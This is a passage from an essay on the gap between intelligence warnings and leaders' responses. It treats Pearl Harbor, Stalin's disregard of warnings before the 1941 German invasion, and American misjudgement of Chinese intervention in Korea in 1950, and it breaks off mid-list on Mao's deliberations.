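# Surprise despite warning and the gap between analysts' alerts and leaders' response

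## What does it mean to be surprised despite warning?

Surprise despite warning occurs when a government has usable notice of an attack or other grave event but is still unprepared when it comes. Historians and political scientists have studied it mostly through wars, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor that December, the North Korean attack of June 1950, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. After each of these attacks, investigators found that there had been visible signs of it, and often that somebody had noticed them. The warning-response gap is the distance between the delivery of a warning and the point at which its recipient believes it and acts on it. Scholars disagree about how many of the major surprises arose in that gap and how many arose earlier, because nobody had gathered or understood the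 facts.

The field grew out of the Cold War, when, according to Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, fear of an unexpected nuclear strike led scholars to ask why governments fall victim to surprise. They took from the military a distinction between strategic and tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, early enough to change policy or preparations, and it usually comes without a date or a place. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is imminent, with some indication of when or where. Cynthia Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the American Department of Defense, used a narrower definition in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), counting a warning as tactical only once the attack is under way or the attacker can no longer call his forces back.

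On either definition, a strategic warning leaves time to act but seldom makes clear what to do, while a tactical warning makes that clear but leaves hardly any time to do it. The two also depend on each other. Grabo observes that without strategic warning, nobody tells intelligence collectors to look harder, and people may ignore or misread the tactical warning when it arrives.

Surprise comes in degrees. The American political scientist Richard Betts, whom Arnold quotes, defines it as the condition of a victim who "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how" the adversary will strike. A government can be right about the first of these and wrong about the rest. Arnold gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They surprised American officials, but the surprise would have been worse if the missiles had become operational before American intelligence found them, and worse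 still if Khrushchev had revealed them publicly first.

### From event to response

Six things have to happen between an adversary's preparations and a useful response. Someone must collect the evidence, analysts must interpret it, someone must communicate their judgment to a person with the power to act, that person must believe it and decide to do something, and subordinates must carry out the decision. Grabo emphasizes the middle steps. She writes that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind, and that the decision-maker who receives it must also recognize it as a warning and trust the people who gave it.

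Outside observers cannot see which step failed between collecting intelligence and acting on it. American forces in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, yet the Japanese still found American planes lined up wingtip to wingtip on the ground. Collection, analysis and communication had all worked, and no one on the islands could doubt that war had begun. Arnold attributes the failure to the time a bureaucracy needs to change its operating procedures, which places it at the last step, response. But to a newspaper reader in December 1941, the Philippines and Hawaii were the same story of American aircraft lost on the ground to an enemy nobody was ready for.

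The public also hears more about warnings that fail than about warnings that work. When a warning works, no attack happens, and Grabo notes that a non-event attracts no attention. Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if an attacker calls off his plan because the victim is now on alert, the prediction of war turns out false and the people who made it look foolish.

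### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The best-known account of what goes wrong in the early steps is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. She defines a signal as a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it, and noise as the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signals around it. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in an operation code-named Magic. One message, which Tokyo sent on 15 November and the Americans translated on 3 December, asked for reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor at least twice a week and urged extra care over secrecy. After the attack, this looks like a check on a target. Before it, the Japanese had a reputation for collecting every scrap of information, and they were making similar inquiries about Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. *Intelligence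 at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the congressional investigation written by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, records that no high-ranking officer in Washington gave the message the importance it has in hindsight.

Warning signals can be hard to detect for reasons other than the volume of irrelevant information. Arnold points out that Japan's own General Staff resisted the Pearl Harbor plan until October, so for most of 1941 there was no settled intention to detect. Silence could also be a signal. In late November Japanese naval radio traffic almost stopped, and on 2 December the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer told his commander that he had no reliable information on four of Japan's aircraft carriers. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modeled the problem using probabilities and concluded that this silence carried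 considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. This is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, the U.S. Navy drew opposite conclusions from the silence. The head of its war plans division later testified that it had convinced him and his colleagues that the Japanese fleet was at sea, while the Navy's intelligence office reported on 1 December that most of the carriers were probably in home waters.

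### The war warning of 27 November 1941

Commanders in Hawaii received explicit warnings as well as signals, however. On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Pearl Harbor, a message that opened, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." *The War Warning of November 27th*, from the Hewitt Inquiry, a later Navy investigation, reproduces it. Stark wrote that negotiations with Japan had ceased and that he expected an aggressive move within the next few days. He listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula to its south, or Borneo, and ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment". The Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, sent a parallel message to Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose troops were responsible for protecting the fleet in harbor. Marshall ordered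 Short to undertake whatever reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary, without alarming the civil population or disclosing intent.

The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review that the two commanders' families had sought in the hope of clearing their names, describes how the men responded to the warning. They discussed it and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. Short prepared against sabotage. He thought Marshall's order to reconnoitre was a wording mistake, since the Navy had taken over long-range patrols earlier that year, and he assumed, without asking Kimmel, that the Navy was flying them. His fighters stayed on four hours' notice, and the ammunition for his anti-aircraft guns was stored some distance from the batteries. Kimmel read "defensive deployment" as an instruction to keep patrolling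 around Wake and Midway islands and hunting for submarines off the harbor. He kept his ships in port with their bows toward the entrance and assumed, without asking Short, that the Army would have its warning service, guns and fighters on alert.

Officials in Washington did not ask either. According to testimony before the Hewitt Inquiry, Stark's planners had expected the carriers to put to sea and the ships and shore defenses to go to a high state of readiness, but they did not spell this out because the Navy usually left its commanders broad discretion. Stark did not require Kimmel to report what he had done. Short did send a report, describing his precautions against sabotage, but apparently nobody in the War Department noticed that it contained nothing about reconnaissance.

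The attack came as a surprise even though officials had considered an air raid. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Secretary of War that a war with Japan might well open with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, he ranked bombing from the air as the greatest danger, followed by torpedo planes and then sabotage, and judged the defenses satisfactory against everything except the first two. Kimmel and Short both received copies of the letter.

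More warnings came in the last days. Kimmel learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were burning their codes, which Army and Navy experts overwhelmingly agreed meant war. He did not tell Short, who later said that the news would have affected him more than anything else, although the Central Intelligence Group cites evidence that Short's own staff had picked it up and told him. On the evening of 6 December an assistant intelligence officer brought Short the transcript of a telephone call the FBI had intercepted, in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft flights, searchlights and the number of ships in harbor. Short and his intelligence chief thought the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Tactical warning came the next morning. An American vessel sighted and attacked a submarine close to the harbor, and Army radar picked up the incoming planes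 130 miles out, but the alarm went no further. The attack killed 2,403 Americans.

Judged by Betts's four words, Pearl Harbor was a partial surprise. American leaders expected war within days but were wrong about where and how it would begin. Stark and his chief planner, Admiral Richmond Turner, later gave different accounts of why the dispatch did not mention Hawaii. Stark generally did not expect a raid there. Turner said that he did, and that he had listed only the places where the Japanese might land troops. Kimmel and Short therefore had good strategic warning of a war but almost no warning of the raid until the last hour. The congressional committee blamed both Washington and the commanders in Hawaii. It found that Washington should have sent Hawaii more of the Magic material, that the commanders already had enough information to reach the right estimate, and that no one could say what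 they would have done with the rest. Half a century later, the Department of Defense reached a similar verdict, adding that a higher alert might not have stopped the attack but could have reduced the losses.

### Betts's thesis

Pearl Harbor invites the conclusion that better sorting of evidence would have saved the day. Betts thought this the wrong lesson to generalize. He set out his reasons in an article of 1980–81 and then, at length, in *Surprise Attack* (1982). Together with his essay of 1978 they make an argument that goes roughly like this:

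1. Most major wars since 1939 have begun with a surprise attack.
2. In most of these cases the victim had substantial evidence of the coming strike before it fell.
3. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.
4. Warning is necessary for avoiding surprise but not sufficient, because without a response it is useless.
5. So surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve, and not because intelligence services fail to warn.

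If Betts is right, much reform after disasters targets the wrong step. Governments tend to respond to a surprise by paying for more intelligence collection or merging agencies. Betts argued in 1978 that the usual remedies, including consolidation, worst-case analysis and official devil's advocates, are either impractical because leaders lack the time for them or create new problems while solving old ones. He wanted more attention to how leaders respond to ample warning and, in his book, to whether NATO's existing forces in Western Europe could get into action when needed. He also criticized scholars for treating surprise as all or nothing and building theories on single cases.

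The argument depends most on the second premise, and it is the one later scholars have disputed. Hindsight reveals the evidence, as Betts knew, and substantial evidence found in an archive may not have been a usable warning at the time. The request for berthing reports was substantial evidence in this sense. The third premise is also incomplete, since a leader can reason well and still dismiss an estimate that later proves correct. Pearl Harbor, which Betts counts among his cases, only partly fits the conclusion, because the men who failed to respond were field commanders and the warning they received pointed elsewhere.

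### Failures to warn and failures to act

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School turn the same contrast into a classification in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a book of sixteen case studies they edited in 2024. In a Type A failure, an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat. In a Type B failure, policymakers have the warning and do not act. Proctor (2025), in a review with the same title as the book, explains that they treat warning as a joint venture in which the service must detect, discern and alert, and the decision-maker must respond. They also think a service's duty to persuade has limits, contrary to the complaint attributed to Henry Kissinger that somebody had warned him but not convinced him. Grabo, who considers a warning useless if it does not convince, would presumably side with Kissinger.

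In these terms, Betts claims that most strategic surprises are Type B. The labels are useful, but some cases can fit either type. Proctor remarks that some chapters of the book don't make clear which type their case belongs to, and that the classification of some cases is debatable. Pearl Harbor is Type A if the threat is a carrier raid on Hawaii, but largely Type B if it is war with Japan.

Betts argued in 1978 that analysis and decision influence each other, so an intelligence failure cannot be cleanly separated from a policy failure. Kimmel did not believe that Hawaii was in danger, so he had not sent anyone to look in the right direction, which is partly why he did not know where the carriers were. Grabo is confident that full use of the available reconnaissance would have averted the disaster. The Department of Defense is more cautious, noting that the Navy lacked the planes to search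 continuously in every direction, though it had cruisers and destroyers that could have stood watch and did not.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes grading each warning on three scales instead of judging it a success or failure: the quality and timeliness of the analysis, how well the warning reached the people who needed it, and how ready they were to take it seriously and consider acting on it. A warning can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, the dispatch of 27 November reached both commanders on the day it was sent but changed very little.

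Locating a failure among the six steps therefore takes the same few facts in every case, whether the recipient is Stalin in 1941, Truman and MacArthur in 1950, the Israeli cabinet in 1973, the British government before the Falklands in 1982 or the American one before Kuwait in 1990:

- What did anyone report, and how long before the attack?
- Who reported it, and whom did it reach?
- How likely did they say the attack was?
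- What did the recipients already believe, and did the report move them?
- What would acting on it have cost them?
- What did they do?

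## What was Stalin told before the German invasion of 1941, and why did he not act on it?

On 22 June 1941 Germany launched Operation Barbarossa, its invasion of the Soviet Union, its partner in a non-aggression pact since August 1939. About three million men attacked along a front of nearly 2,000 miles. Mallinson (2021), reviewing two histories of the campaign, finds the completeness of the surprise the most extraordinary thing about it. Unlike Kimmel and Short, who had expected the war to start somewhere else, Stalin had received months of warnings that correctly identified the attacker, the border and, by the end, the day.

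Hitler signed the invasion plan on 18 December 1940. According to *Stalin's Missed Chance*, by the Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, it set 15 May 1941 as the approximate date for finishing preparations and called for defeating the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over. The clause about Britain is important to nearly everything that follows, but Soviet agents never obtained the document.

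### The warnings

The first report reached Moscow on 29 December 1940, eleven days after Hitler signed the order to prepare the invasion. General Vasily Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, cabled that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March. When Moscow asked for clarification, Tupikov replied on 4 January that his information came from a highly secret order and not from rumor. Meltyukhov counts this as a real success for Soviet intelligence, but notes that Tupikov's source had not seen the order and that the date was wrong. The source also said the Germans expected to defeat Britain in the spring and then turn east, which was the reverse of the plan. Stalin's best warning therefore implied from the start that Germany would attack only after Britain fell.

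In the spring foreign governments also warned Stalin. On 20 March Sumner Welles, the acting American Secretary of State, privately told the Soviet ambassador that Washington had further confirmation that Germany was planning to attack, as Welles's (1941) *Memorandum* of the conversation records. In April Churchill sent Stalin a personal message, reprinted by the history site Weapons and Warfare. He wrote that the Germans had started moving three of their five Panzer divisions from Romania to southern Poland once they thought they had won over Yugoslavia, but had cancelled the move on hearing of the revolution in Belgrade. Churchill left Stalin to draw the conclusion himself. He also attributed the news to "a trusted agent" to hide that British codebreakers had read German signals, so Stalin could not know how good the evidence was.

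Other evidence was visible from the ground. German reconnaissance planes had been photographing the western Soviet Union since February, and on 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one down near Rovno, in Ukraine. The crew blew it up, but searchers recovered cameras, film of a railway station and scraps of a marked map. Vasily Khristoforov, drawing on Russian security service archives, gives totals for the border violations in *The First Days of the War*. On 21 April the Soviet government handed the German embassy a list of 80 violations in just over three weeks. On 12 June Lavrenty Beria, who ran the interior ministry and its border troops, reported that 185 German aircraft had crossed the frontier since October, about half of them since the beginning of May. Some had flown a hundred kilometers or more, often toward new fortifications and large garrisons. Border guards logged another 104 crossings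 from the German side between 10 and 21 June.

Soviet officers also counted the German troops. They tended to count too many, and Military Review's *Intelligence service* notes that one summary early in 1941 listed the headquarters of a German division that did not exist. But their overall picture was accurate. On the evening of 22 June, Red Army intelligence's *Intelligence report No. 1* stated that the day's fighting had confirmed its 20 June data on the German forces at the border.

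Reports of German intentions were more mixed. Military Review's *Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?* says that on 25 April Tupikov judged that a clash would come within the current year, perhaps sooner. The day before, the German naval attaché in Moscow had told Berlin that the British ambassador was predicting war for 22 June, according to a summary in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. So the correct date was already circulating as diplomatic gossip, along with several wrong ones.

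The most famous of the agents was Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo. Meltyukhov argues that his reputation owes something to hindsight. Sorge's published reports contain errors and contradictions, and because he relied on officials at the German embassy for information, he sometimes passed on German disinformation without knowing it. His last telegram before the invasion, dated 20 June, concerned the inevitability of war. A telegram from Sofia on the same day gave 21 or 22 June as the possible date. Both appear in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian catalog of documents, along with a 4 June telegram from the Soviet envoy in Hungary relaying a Slovak colleague's account of German preparations.

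By then Stalin had dismissed the most direct warning. Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence in the state security commissariat, had an agent on the German air staff. In a memoir translated by the Espionage History Archive as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin recalled an emergency message from Berlin on 16 June that Hitler had made a final decision to attack on the 22nd. Stalin called Fitin and his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, to the Kremlin the next day. The published text of the report Stalin received, however, gives no date and states only that German preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote on it, in much coarser words, that Merkulov could send his "source" to the devil because the man was spreading disinformation. A *New York Times* review, reposted by the forum member jazzeum, says that he "retorted with an expletive".

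### Whaley's count

Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, made the best-known tally of these warnings in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), which lists 84 separate reports believed to have reached Soviet intelligence in the year before the invasion. Later writers give slightly different versions of the figure. Steury (2006), a CIA historian, mentions a count of 87 in a review of David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, and Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* states that Stalin himself allegedly received more than 80.

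The last version changes what Whaley counted. He counted separate reports that Soviet intelligence probably received, which Stalin may not have read. Steury adds that Whaley had far less access to Soviet material than later historians did. The figure also leaves out reports, received by the same offices, that Germany would not attack or would attack Britain first, so it doesn't show what share of the reports were warnings. In *Soviet Plans to Respond to German Military Preparations* (2025), Vadim Myakota and Sergei Kudryashov, who work at the Russian defense ministry's archive and the Institute of Russian History, point out that the dates agents predicted kept passing without an attack, which gave readers grounds for doubting the next one.

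### How the reports reached Stalin

At least five Soviet organizations collected foreign intelligence, including the army, the navy, the security police and the foreign ministry. Meltyukhov thinks that the agents gathered about as much as anyone could have, but that the small analytical staff in Moscow was the weak point because it could not filter out German disinformation before it reached the Kremlin. In practice, the chief of each service chose what to send up and how to describe it.

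On 20 March 1941, General Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent the leadership a report that described the German build-up and set out several versions of the attack plan that his agents had picked up. One version was close to the real plan, with army groups advancing on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack the Soviet Union after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that rumors and documents pointing to war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

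Sources disagree over whether Golikov believed this. Weapons and Warfare writes that he "either accepted Stalin's view or at least pandered to it". HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book, says he withheld or altered some reports. Meltyukhov is more lenient because the material was contradictory and included news of Anglo-German talks that seemed to support Golikov's position. Still, Golikov had clear incentives to agree with Stalin. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941, while Golikov prospered.

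Myakota and Kudryashov read the memoranda that Golikov, Beria and the head of the navy sent to Stalin, and concluded that all three fitted their assessments to his opinion. On 2 June, for example, Beria described German deployments in detail, then reasoned that if Germany really wanted war with the Soviet Union, the war would probably result from a German agreement with Britain. Anderson (2000), in a review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, quotes this as typical of the reports Stalin received from his best-informed sources, which combined accurate facts with soothing predictions.

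This complicates the idea that Barbarossa is a plain case of a leader ignoring his intelligence service. Stalin did reject what Fitin sent him. But Golikov told him in writing that the warnings were false. In the terms of Grønning and Stenslie this is a Type A failure, a service that did not sound the alarm, and yet the person most responsible for it was the recipient. (Whether this counts as politicization depends on how one defines the word, a matter for a later section.)

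### Stalin's reasons

Whatever part his temperament played, Stalin had reasons, and it is possible to reconstruct them fairly well from what he and his officials did.

Stalin was convinced, Steury writes, that Hitler would attempt nothing until he had settled with Britain. Germany had already lost one war on two fronts. It was also getting Soviet raw materials by trade, and Moscow stepped up the deliveries in March and April 1941, so Hitler seemed to have little reason to invade for what he could buy. Stalin misjudged Hitler's estimate of the Red Army. The Germans planned a single campaign of about five months and expected to win by the autumn, so they did not think they were starting a long war on two fronts.

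Stalin also thought Britain wanted to draw him into the war. Britain was fighting Germany without another great power as an ally, and it had an obvious interest in a German-Soviet war. Steury grants that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt. His suspicion also had some basis in British conduct. In May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own. Anderson, following Gorodetsky, describes how the British then deliberately played on Soviet fears of a separate Anglo-German peace, in the same few weeks that they were sending Stalin true warnings.

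Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans encouraged this expectation. If Hitler was massing troops to extract grain, oil or territory, he would present his demands first, and Stalin would have time to bargain or mobilize. Myakota and Kudryashov note that the General Staff similarly thought the Germans would need ten to fifteen days to deploy, and quite possibly expected a declaration of war beforehand. The assumption that an ultimatum would come was Stalin's most dangerous, because it explained the build-up as well as a planned invasion did. He could read the arrival of more German divisions as a sign that Hitler would bargain harder.

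Finally, Stalin feared that mobilizing would bring on the war he wanted to put off, a general problem with acting on warnings. Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador, wrote at the time that he was firmly convinced Stalin aimed to keep the Soviet Union out of a clash with Germany, in a dispatch that RHGA, a Russian humanities academy, reprints.

Each belief let Stalin discount part of the evidence. He could take the German troops as a sign of a coming ultimatum, Churchill's message as a provocation, and an agent with a precise report from inside the German air staff as a plant. Steury writes that once Stalin suspected a conspiracy to deceive him, even slight ambiguity confirmed it. The number of warnings is therefore a poor guide to how much they should have moved him, because even eighty reports will not change a leader's mind if they all fit the theory he already holds.

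German deception targeted these beliefs. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, reprints two letters in which Hitler tells Stalin that the troops in the east are sheltering from British bombers and concealing preparations to invade Britain, and gives his word as head of state that he will not attack. Steury warns that some will question the letters' authenticity, though he finds them hard to dismiss. Khristoforov adds that most of the German strike aircraft stayed in the west until the last days before the invasion. Schulenburg, who sincerely opposed the war, accidentally made things worse because his private efforts to prevent it fitted in with the official reassurances. Whaley thought deception was the main explanation for the surprise. He disagreed with Wohlstetter's emphasis on noise because noise leaves people unsure, whereas he thought the Germans had made Stalin quite sure of the wrong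 thing.

### What the Soviet government did

Stalin did respond to the build-up, but slowly and in secret. The army used training exercises as cover to call up more than 802,000 reservists, about a quarter of those it planned to mobilize in a war. It needed 939 trains to move them and their units west, but the railways were still running on a peacetime schedule. By 22 June, according to Myakota and Kudryashov, 83 trains had arrived, 455 were on the way and 401 had not started loading.

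In May the General Staff drafted a bolder plan, to strike the German army while it was still deploying. The document dates from 15 May or shortly after and bears the names of Semyon Timoshenko, the defense commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of staff. Myakota and Kudryashov examined the original, an unsigned handwritten draft with at least 68 corrections on 15 sheets. They found no record that Stalin discussed it, although they think the generals may have raised the idea with him on 19 May. They also doubt the plan would have worked, because its drafters overrated the Red Army and underrated the Germans.

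Some writers treat this draft as proof that Stalin was about to attack Germany and Hitler beat him to it. Meltyukhov holds a version of this view and believes the attack was originally set for 12 June. The evidence for that date is a penciled note on an earlier plan. Myakota and Kudryashov point out that the note has no year, that its words and figures are in different pencils, and that the plan describes a counteroffensive in a war already under way. Gorodetsky (1989) argued against the preemption claim before the Soviet archives opened, and Anderson thinks he has demolished it.

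On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement that Germany had made no demands and was faithfully observing the pact. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* gives the text. The statement makes some sense as an invitation to Berlin to confirm this or present its demands, but Berlin did not reply. Meanwhile, Soviet officers on the frontier read in *Pravda* that the rumors of war were groundless.

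On the evening before the invasion, a German soldier, Alfred Liskow, swam across the river Bug and told Soviet border guards that the attack would start at dawn. Zhukov recalled in his memoirs, quoted by Gateway to Russia, that Stalin "immediately agreed to put the troops on alert". The order went out around midnight, with an instruction not to respond to provocations. At about three in the morning, air units in the Baltic district received orders to take off at once on combat missions. Half an hour later the district commander cancelled them because he suspected a German provocation, although he already had reports that German aircraft had crossed the border. His district lost 133 planes that day. Khristoforov puts Soviet air force losses across the whole front at 1,200 planes, 900 of them on the ground. Mallinson writes that when Stalin heard about the invasion, he insisted that German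 generals, not Hitler, were responsible, and hours passed before he issued a general order to fight back.

### Gorodetsky and Murphy

Historians still disagree about how to judge Stalin's failure to act. Gorodetsky, a historian who worked in Russian and Western archives, argues that Stalin's policy was coherent but mistaken. In his account, the intelligence was ambiguous and tended to reinforce quite rational assumptions, and Stalin appeased Hitler to avoid a war he could not win while he rebuilt the army. Gorodetsky concludes that even with hindsight it is hard to think of an alternative that Stalin "could have safely pursued". Murphy argues that the intelligence was good and plentiful, but that Stalin refused to see it and made it dangerous for anyone to show it to him. According to the *New York Times* review of Murphy's book, the regime arrested about 300 senior service personnel in June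 1941 alone.

Murphy and Gorodetsky disagree less than this suggests. Gorodetsky also blames Stalin for the climate of fear that distorted the reports, and Steury, who mostly sides with Murphy, thinks the two accounts fit together. They disagree mainly about how clear the warnings were. Murphy's evidence on this point has a weakness, because he had little access to the archives and relied heavily on published collections of documents. Meltyukhov complains that the editors of such collections pick the reports that turned out to be right. Steury also finds Murphy uncritical in places, for instance in treating German troop movements of July 1940 as signs of an attack that was still eleven months away.

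Gorodetsky's account is weaker on Hitler. Anderson objects that Gorodetsky treats the invasion as a product of the diplomacy of 1940 and neglects years of evidence that Hitler wanted a war in the east. Anyone who had considered that evidence would have thought an attack more likely from the start. Anderson also notes that Stalin had made his own problem worse, since the Soviet demand that Britain recognize the annexation of the Baltic states was one of the main obstacles to better relations between the two countries.

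The documents from the winter and early spring support Gorodetsky. The reports gave the wrong dates and conditions for an attack, and Tupikov's first warning, read literally, supported Stalin's theory. The documents increasingly support Murphy as June goes on, when the flights, troop counts and agents' reports all pointed to an invasion, and Golikov and Beria were repeating Stalin's own opinions to him as if they were independent assessments.

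Gorodetsky's question about alternatives also covers only part of the failure. Stalin could have been much better prepared for the invasion without striking first or joining Britain, even if nothing he did that spring could have prevented it. Myakota and Kudryashov, who are sympathetic to his dilemma, think that bringing the troops to readiness in time would have helped avoid heavy losses. They estimate that of the 108 divisions assigned to cover the frontier, about 40, none at full strength, could put up armed resistance in the first hours.

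## Why did MacArthur and Washington discount the signs that China would enter the Korean War in 1950?

In late November 1950 about 300,000 Chinese soldiers attacked an American-led army in North Korea that expected to win the war within weeks. American intelligence had followed the Chinese build-up across the border since July. American troops had captured nearly a hundred Chinese prisoners, and at the start of November a Chinese attack had almost wiped out an American battalion. But the official estimates American leaders read that autumn mostly shared their view, so they had less to reject than Stalin, who had dismissed the reports of his best agents in 1941.

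The war had begun on 25 June, when communist North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, which divided the two. The United States sent troops under the United Nations flag. General Douglas MacArthur ran occupied Japan and commanded American forces in the Far East from Tokyo. On 15 September he landed an army behind the invaders at Inchon, and within two weeks he had scattered them. He could then stop at the parallel or go on to reunify Korea as far as the Yalu river, its northern border with the Chinese region of Manchuria.

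### Zhou Enlai's message

MacArthur's headquarters, the Far East Command, counted 116,000 regular Chinese troops in Manchuria in July, 217,000 in early August and 246,000 in late September, with a possible maximum of 450,000, according to *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988), a study in the CIA's journal. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001), a later study in the same journal, reports that intercepted Chinese messages had also pointed to the buildup as early as July.

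The best-known warning came through K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing. His first report to reach Washington, on 21 September, was mild. He thought the Chinese knew that American bombers could destroy their cities, and he saw little sign of civil defense. Then, shortly after midnight on 3 October, Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, summoned him. Two days later the State Department described the conversation to its embassies in a circular, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950). Zhou had said that China would send troops into North Korea if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

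The Chinese record, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), contains a vaguer warning than the one that reached Washington. Zhou said that if the Americans crossed the 38th parallel, China could not sit by and "will take charge" of the matter, but he did not mention troops. If the published text is complete, somebody between Zhou and Washington turned a hint into an explicit military threat. Warnings usually get weaker as they are passed up. Zhou also called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces. Panikkar objected that the Americans might cross within twelve hours and that India would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

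Zhou's message should have mattered, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had been willing to let MacArthur cross the parallel only if the Soviet Union and China neither sent major forces into North Korea nor clearly threatened to. But on 29 September Secretary of Defense George Marshall had made this condition less clear by telling MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. Marshall's message to General Short in 1941 had also left a commander to work out what Washington meant. Heeding Zhou would have meant halting a winning army, giving the North Koreans time to recover and abandoning a unified Korea that seemed weeks away.

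Cohen thinks later writers have overstated the importance of Panikkar's message. Officials already assumed that China was involved to some degree, so the message did not seem to them a sharp change. On 6 October a Pentagon intelligence committee judged that China had become more able to intervene but that its threat might be hollow. The CIA (1950) interpreted a recent public speech by Zhou as pointing to "less drastic actions" than an occupation of North Korea. When American troops crossed the parallel and China did not appear to respond, analysts became more confident that it would stay out.

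### The CIA memorandum and Wake Island

Truman asked for a set of estimates on the Far East before he met MacArthur. The result, CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), is dated 12 October, and the intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all concurred in it. It calls full-scale Chinese intervention "a continuing possibility" but, barring a Soviet decision for global war, "not probable in 1950". (How a president is likely to hear the word "possibility" is a question for a later section.)

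According to the memorandum, intervening would bring China prestige, keep a Western-aligned state off its border and protect the power stations on the Yalu. But war with the United States might bring down the new communist regime. The Chinese army would suffer badly without Soviet air cover, and Soviet help would make China more dependent on Moscow. The analysts also thought that the best moment to intervene had passed while the North Koreans could still fight, and that covert aid offered most of the same benefits at less risk. They had considered several of China's motives but gave them too little weight.

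Truman and MacArthur met on Wake Island, in the Pacific, on 15 October. *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950) covers ten pages of discussion about rebuilding Korea before Truman asks about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur answered. He said interference would have been decisive in the first or second month, but no longer. China had 300,000 men in Manchuria, he said, but could get only 50,000 or 60,000 across the Yalu, and if they tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, there would be "the greatest slaughter". The record shows no one questioning this. MacArthur went on to discuss the Russians, and then the presidential adviser Averell Harriman asked about war criminals.

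MacArthur had evidence for his confidence. His analysts had reported that a North Korean division needed more than 200 tons of supplies a day to fight, and that by early autumn American bombing had cut supplies to some divisions to about a tenth of that. The finding was sound, but it was about the North Korean army, not China's. He also shared Washington's view of Moscow, at least in part. Rusk, then an Assistant Secretary of State, recorded him as saying that China would not declare war without assurances of Russian support.

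Plans already assumed that MacArthur was right and China would stay out of the war. He hoped to have the Eighth Army, his main force, back in Japan by Christmas, and Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted one of MacArthur's divisions for Europe by January.

### An adversary who had not decided

China had made its decision about two days before MacArthur spoke. Rose writes that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, cabled Stalin on 2 October that China would intervene, and a Chinese version of such a telegram exists. The Soviet archives hold a very different message from Mao, also dated 2 October. The Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, forwarded it to Stalin in Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov [Stalin]*. Mao wrote that China had planned to send several divisions if the enemy crossed the parallel, but now thought it "better to show patience". His troops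 were badly equipped, the Americans might beat them, and an open war could drag in the Soviet Union and ruin China's plans for peaceful reconstruction. He added that he had not made a final decision. Roshchin was puzzled, because Chinese leaders had repeatedly told Soviet officials the opposite.

The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* presents both versions of Mao's message to Stalin. The Soviet version is better evidence of what Stalin read, since it includes the ambassador's comments and a distribution list, while the Chinese version may be a draft that Mao never sent. If so, Zhou warned Panikkar within hours of Mao telling Stalin that China should wait.

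The wavering went on for ten more days:

- On 4 October most of the leaders at a meeting in Beijing thought sending troops too risky. Mao answered, in the summary on commonprogram.science (1950), that it would be "shameful" to stand by, and set 15 October for entry.
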